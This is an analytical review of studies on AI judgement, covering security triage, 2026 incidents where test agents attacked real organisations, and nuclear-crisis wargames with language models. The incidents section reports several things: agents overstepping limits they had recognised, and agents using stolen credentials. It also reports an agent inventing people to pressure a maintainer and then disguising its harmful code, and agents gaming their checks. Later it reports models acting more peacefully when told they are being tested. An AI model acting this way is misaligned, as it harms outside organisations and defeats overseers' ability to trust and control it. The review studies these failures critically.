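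So requiring outside confirmation may have excluded some real findings. It is unclear how many false ones it removed, because the paper puts the false-positive rate below 20% in one place and says in another that the checks can't produce false positives. A poorly chosen check can produce them. The approach still makes sense for finding flaws, because if a model can prove its claim, its confidence doesn't need to be accurate. Such confirmation is much less available in triage.

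The researchers have an interest in the result, because they built the two specialised models and conclude that security needs specialised models. They also wrote the web applications and generated some of the models' training data from them. On the 150 functions, which another team had collected, their model raised four fewer false alarms than Codex, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their summary, they also report that models without special tools or procedures found 4% to 8% of the flaws in the applications, but the counts they list come to 17 of 118, or 14%. The high rate of false reports is more believable than the claim that specialised models are the solution, because the high rate appears in models from three companies and the researchers publish the counts.

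### Agents that attacked real organisations

A model investigating a break-in also has to judge which systems it may touch and whether its instructions still make sense. In 2026, agents being tested got this wrong on real networks, and three organisations published accounts of the agents' reasoning.

An agent may fail to recognise a limit, or it may recognise the limit and go on anyway. Only the first error counts against its judgement of the situation, although the second may be more alarming. A person who climbs a fence after reading the warning sign, for example, has understood the situation.

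| Agents | What the testers had told them | Did they recognise the limit? | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Everything is simulated and there is no internet access | Yes, they saw that the target was real | Went on |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | The same | Suspected it, then decided everything was simulated | Went on |
| Anthropic research model, one run | The same | Yes, but late | Stopped |
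| OpenAI agents, about 700 | Use only one specified flaw in one target | Often, in the transcripts examined | Nearly all went on |
| Mostly Mythos 5, 10 of 122 runs at AISI | Internet access is allowed; no ban on acting against outsiders | Unclear | Went on |

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which an agent broke into a real organisation. In each, the agent had been told to retrieve hidden text from a fictional company. The instructions did not limit where it could look, and they said it had no internet access when someone had in fact left the connection open. A realistic target was also little evidence that the organisation was real, since designers of such exercises try to make them realistic.

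In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the company's system was real. In two runs, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise, so it also misjudged whether it had permission. In the other two, it seems to have recognised the limit and continued anyway.

Mythos 5 misjudged its situation. It was about to publish harmful code on a public site, and it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it then decided that it was in an exercise. It didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the site's security, which were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the situation was staged. (A model's training text ends before anyone uses the model, so the current date can look wrong to it.) When real computers began to run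 the code, 15 in all, it took them for part of the exercise. Klein found a similar explaining away of clues in bad human decisions.

Mythos 5 also seems to have treated "probably a simulation" as enough reason to continue. An agent that trusts its instructions might reasonably start with odds of 999 to 1 that everything it encounters is simulated. A clue ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation would lower those odds to about 100 to 1, so "simulation" would still be the better guess. But a 1% chance of harming a real company is far too high when stopping would only leave an exercise unfinished.

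The research model, the newest of the three, had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application before it noticed that the machine belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped without prompting. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents. The models faced different situations, so the research model may have seen a clearer clue.

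The agents that attacked Hugging Face had much less excuse, because their instructions named the one flaw they could use. METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and found none that had decided the attack was an intended part of it. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server". Another gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. Of 533 agents already active on a shared message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

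Some of the agents drew fine distinctions. One declined to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it thought the email would manipulate someone outside the test. These agents could evidently tell what was permitted, but most of them went ahead anyway.

METR based the finding about recognition on only 10 to 30 transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the work of reading those transcripts, and it was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR worried that GPT-5.6 Sol described the agents too charitably. That concern applies less to the agents' own written admissions.

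Many of the agents had also recognised that they were out of their depth. The testers had unintentionally given them tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way, and the agents that realised this looked for ways to cheat. METR's search found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so. One reasoned that it had no user to notify. A SOC can at least remove that excuse by giving agents an easy way to hand a case back, although the agents at OpenAI did not look for one.

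The agents' judgement did fail on other points. They believed that a program would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI ran no such check, and the answers the agents had already worked out would have passed. The agents also tried to predict when their computers would restart. One had very little data but told the others to prepare for a wave of restarts at a particular time, and it didn't come. METR calls the early predictions overconfident. However, other agents soon pointed out that the prediction had failed, and one agent gave up an attempt to learn about the check after estimating the risk to its own task at over 10%.

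AISI's *Incident Report* is harder to interpret. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so reaching the internet did not indicate that anything was wrong. AISI also had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear unsolvable within its scope. But agents also took unsanctioned action in runs where they had everything they needed. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35.

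In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This suggests the agent knew the maintainer would object. It doesn't show that the agent believed the maintainer was real, because a character in a simulation can object too. AISI says it can't be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and calls its evidence so far "a mixed picture".

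Nobody has run the same tests on people. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to the lengths Mythos 5 did would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise. That seems likely, but a person whose employer had said everything was simulated would also have started with the wrong belief.

The people who faced these attacks had mixed success against them. The maintainer in AISI's case refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed that an agent had broken in.

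## Crises between states: models compared with experts

A government may never find out that it misjudged a crisis, whereas a company that misses an intruder usually finds out eventually. If a government threatens a rival and the rival doesn't attack, historians can argue for decades about whether the threat worked or the rival never meant to attack.

Crises between states are a hard case both for trusting human intuition and for replacing it. Crises are rare and feedback is poor, so experts lack the conditions that Kahneman and Klein say skilled intuition requires. A model can't make up for this by learning from more cases, because there are no more cases to learn from. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, points out that in 80 years of nuclear weapons, nobody has used one in a crisis between great powers. This may be because leaders are deeply averse to using them, or because they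 have been lucky.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But a model could write the assessments and options that those people read. To find out what models might advise, researchers use war games, in which players make decisions for a country in an invented crisis.

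### Experts and models in the same game

In the most direct comparison, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, government, intelligence or academic research and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

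The game had two moves. In the first, teams recommended a response and set rules for when US forces could fire, including with a new AI weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained. In the second move, the teams learnt that the president had used the weapon, regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. China then either pushed for more or tried to keep things as they were, and the teams had to respond.

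GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. For each team, one model wrote a discussion among six imagined experts and then chose their actions. The researchers compared how often each model and the human experts chose each of the 21 possible actions. They found no statistically significant difference for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o, but with 48 human teams they could easily have missed some differences.

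The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and less aggressive in others. In the first move, all three models were more in favour of holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more in favour of letting the AI weapon choose targets. In the second move, all three wanted to increase weapons production more often than the experts did. The table shows how often teams acted aggressively in the second move, depending on what they had done in the first.

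| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The experts' 65% could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%, so GPT-4 may not have differed from them. Payne says the study found that models were significantly more aggressive than people, but Lamparth and colleagues claim only that the models' responses "can be more aggressive".

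The models were much worse at imitating the variety among experts. Changing the imagined players' age, gender or profession made no significant difference to what a team chose, and neither did describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths". The imagined experts made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions told them to argue. A president who asked one of these models for six opinions would in effect have got the same opinion each time. This is a serious loss when nobody knows the right answer, because disagreement among advisers may be the best warning that a choice is doubtful.

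### Escalation that depends on the set-up

Also in 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran games in which a single model played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the results. All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and some escalations were sudden and even nuclear. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers.

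Elbaum and Panter tested whether language models have an aggressive disposition by repeating part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Separately, they added fewer than 50 words to the roughly 1,800-word instructions, asking the model to think about its strategy before it acted. Actions scored from −2 (for example, starting peace talks) to 60 (a nuclear attack).

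| Set-up | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 |
| Temperature 0.5, original instructions | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01, original instructions | 3.33 |
| Temperature 1, told to weigh aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 |
| Temperature 1, told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 |

Changing one setting nearly halved the score, and a sentence or two cut it by more than half. The model was the same throughout, so the original score describes how it behaved in one set-up rather than a fixed disposition.

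This is weaker evidence that the model gave better advice. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that surrendered on the first day would have scored very well. They ran only ten games per set-up. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation instruction, but the original games had only about six. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The same result could support more caution. If one added sentence makes a model less aggressive, another could presumably make it more aggressive without anyone intending it.

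### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

Payne put newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in charge of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that it was unintended.

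At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those the accident rule had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it chose. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

These numbers are alarming, but the game's rules partly explain them. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. So a model that made a concession would usually have lost territory. Unlike the models, real leaders also have to live in the country afterwards. No people played the game, so it is unclear whether experts would have shown more restraint under the same rules.

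GPT-5.2's behaviour is harder to explain by the rules, because it changed so much while they stayed the same. In games without a deadline, it typically went no further than nuclear posturing, and it lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it typically went beyond threatening an all-out nuclear strike, and it won six of eight. The scenarios also differed, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. Still, a government that had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it far more cautious than it was with them.

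### The same crisis, asked again

A model can also give inconsistent advice about the same crisis. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, adapted the Taiwan Strait game to allow free-form answers from five models. They asked each model the same question 20 times and compared every pair of answers.

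To compare two answers, a program turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It matches each word with the most similar one in the other answer and combines the similarities into a score *B*, which is 1 for identical texts. The inconsistency of a set of answers is the average of 1 − *B* over all 190 pairs. In a trial on other texts, replacing words with synonyms produced an average inconsistency of 0.08, rearranging sentences produced 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the wording as close as possible produced 0.37. The researchers therefore took 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning, and all five models typically scored well above that.

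One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. The first advised diplomacy through the United Nations, more military aid and the withdrawal of a damaged destroyer. The second advised a closed meeting of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million for automated defences and permission to use flares against militia vessels. The plans differ, but both favour talks and stronger defences. The pair scored about twice as high as texts whose meaning the researchers had changed, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean strong disagreement. Two experts' answers would probably score high as well.

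Rewording the question also changed the answers, though less than randomness did at the usual settings. Shrivastava and colleagues set the temperature to zero and gave the four OpenAI models 20 versions of the question with the same meaning. The answers varied more than a change of wording alone would explain, and about as much as they did at a temperature of 0.2.

Fixed options make disagreement easier to see. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. About half concerned escalation, and for these the options were to do nothing forceful, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the countries and added sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 questions, and each model answered every question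 five times.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The table covers the escalation questions. The options appeared in a new random order each time, which may account for some of the variation. A mixed set of answers also doesn't mean that the model was evenly split. If a model has a 10% chance of choosing a nuclear option each time, its five answers will include both nuclear and non-nuclear options with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵, or about 41%. But a leader who asks only once can't see from that answer that the next might be nuclear.

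Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers. That rate is much lower than in Payne's games, even though both studies included GPT-5.2, so it evidently depends on the test. A model's answers to one kind of question also aren't a safe guide to its general behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

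Some of the differences in the models' answers between countries may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues read, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

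A change that depends on language is much harder to defend. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last round of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. The models were told that their leaders expected to win and that launching would win at once, without retaliation. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of 30 English runs and 17% of 30 Japanese ones. When its side was winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. With the question still in English, adding an instruction to reason in English raised the 40% rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37%.

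Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. Launching was always the winning move, so these results are weak evidence of what the models would advise in a real crisis.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) covers 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in scenarios where the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost were each either low or high. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when the question began with "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's average went down.

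The sentence also changed which fact mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support; they did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths overall.

A model could reasonably take the added sentence as a request to put human values first, so the addition changes more than the wording. But a general asking for advice probably wouldn't include it. A model may therefore be more reluctant to go to war in a safety test that makes its purpose obvious than in actual use.

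### Judging a decision when nobody knows the right one

None of this shows that experts decide better. Lamparth and colleagues designed their game to have no best action, so where a model differed from the experts, either could have been wiser. The experts might also share a mistake, perhaps one they learnt from the same few historical cases. They were also playing a game, and we don't know whether they would have chosen the same actions if real lives had been at stake.

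Instability is a defect whichever answer is right. If launching was right in Touchent's level game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong in 83% of the Japanese runs. If launching was wrong, it was wrong in 93% of the English runs. It launched in 55% of runs across both languages, so it can't have been right more often than that. In general, if one option is best and the facts stay the same, a model can't be right more often than it gives its most common answer.

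Switching between options does little harm if they are about equally good, which may excuse some of the variation in the free-text answers. A country may also want to be unpredictable, as a poker player does. But its leaders should then choose the odds of each option deliberately, and they would probably not want those odds to depend on the language in which an aide typed the question.

Experts may also give unstable answers, since inconsistency is a large part of why simple formulas often beat them. None of these studies gave the same experts the same crisis twice. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers to their scenarios to see what experts choose and how much they agree. If researchers also gave the same experts reworded versions of some scenarios a few weeks later, they could compare the stability of experts and models without needing to know the right answers.

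An adviser needs to be consistent, but that is not enough, because one who always recommends war is also consistent. In the escalation questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model and also chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

Forecasts offer a better test, because the opponent's next move shows whether a leader's prediction was correct, even when nobody can say what the leader should have done. Payne recorded the models' predictions and found them generally accurate in games without a deadline, but in games with one they sometimes failed badly. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a large conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had tended to threaten more than it did. GPT-5.2 instead chose a broad nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. The pattern Gemini relied on had held for most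 of the game, and an experienced person might have relied on it too. Experts could make their own predictions from the same game records, and researchers could score both sets.
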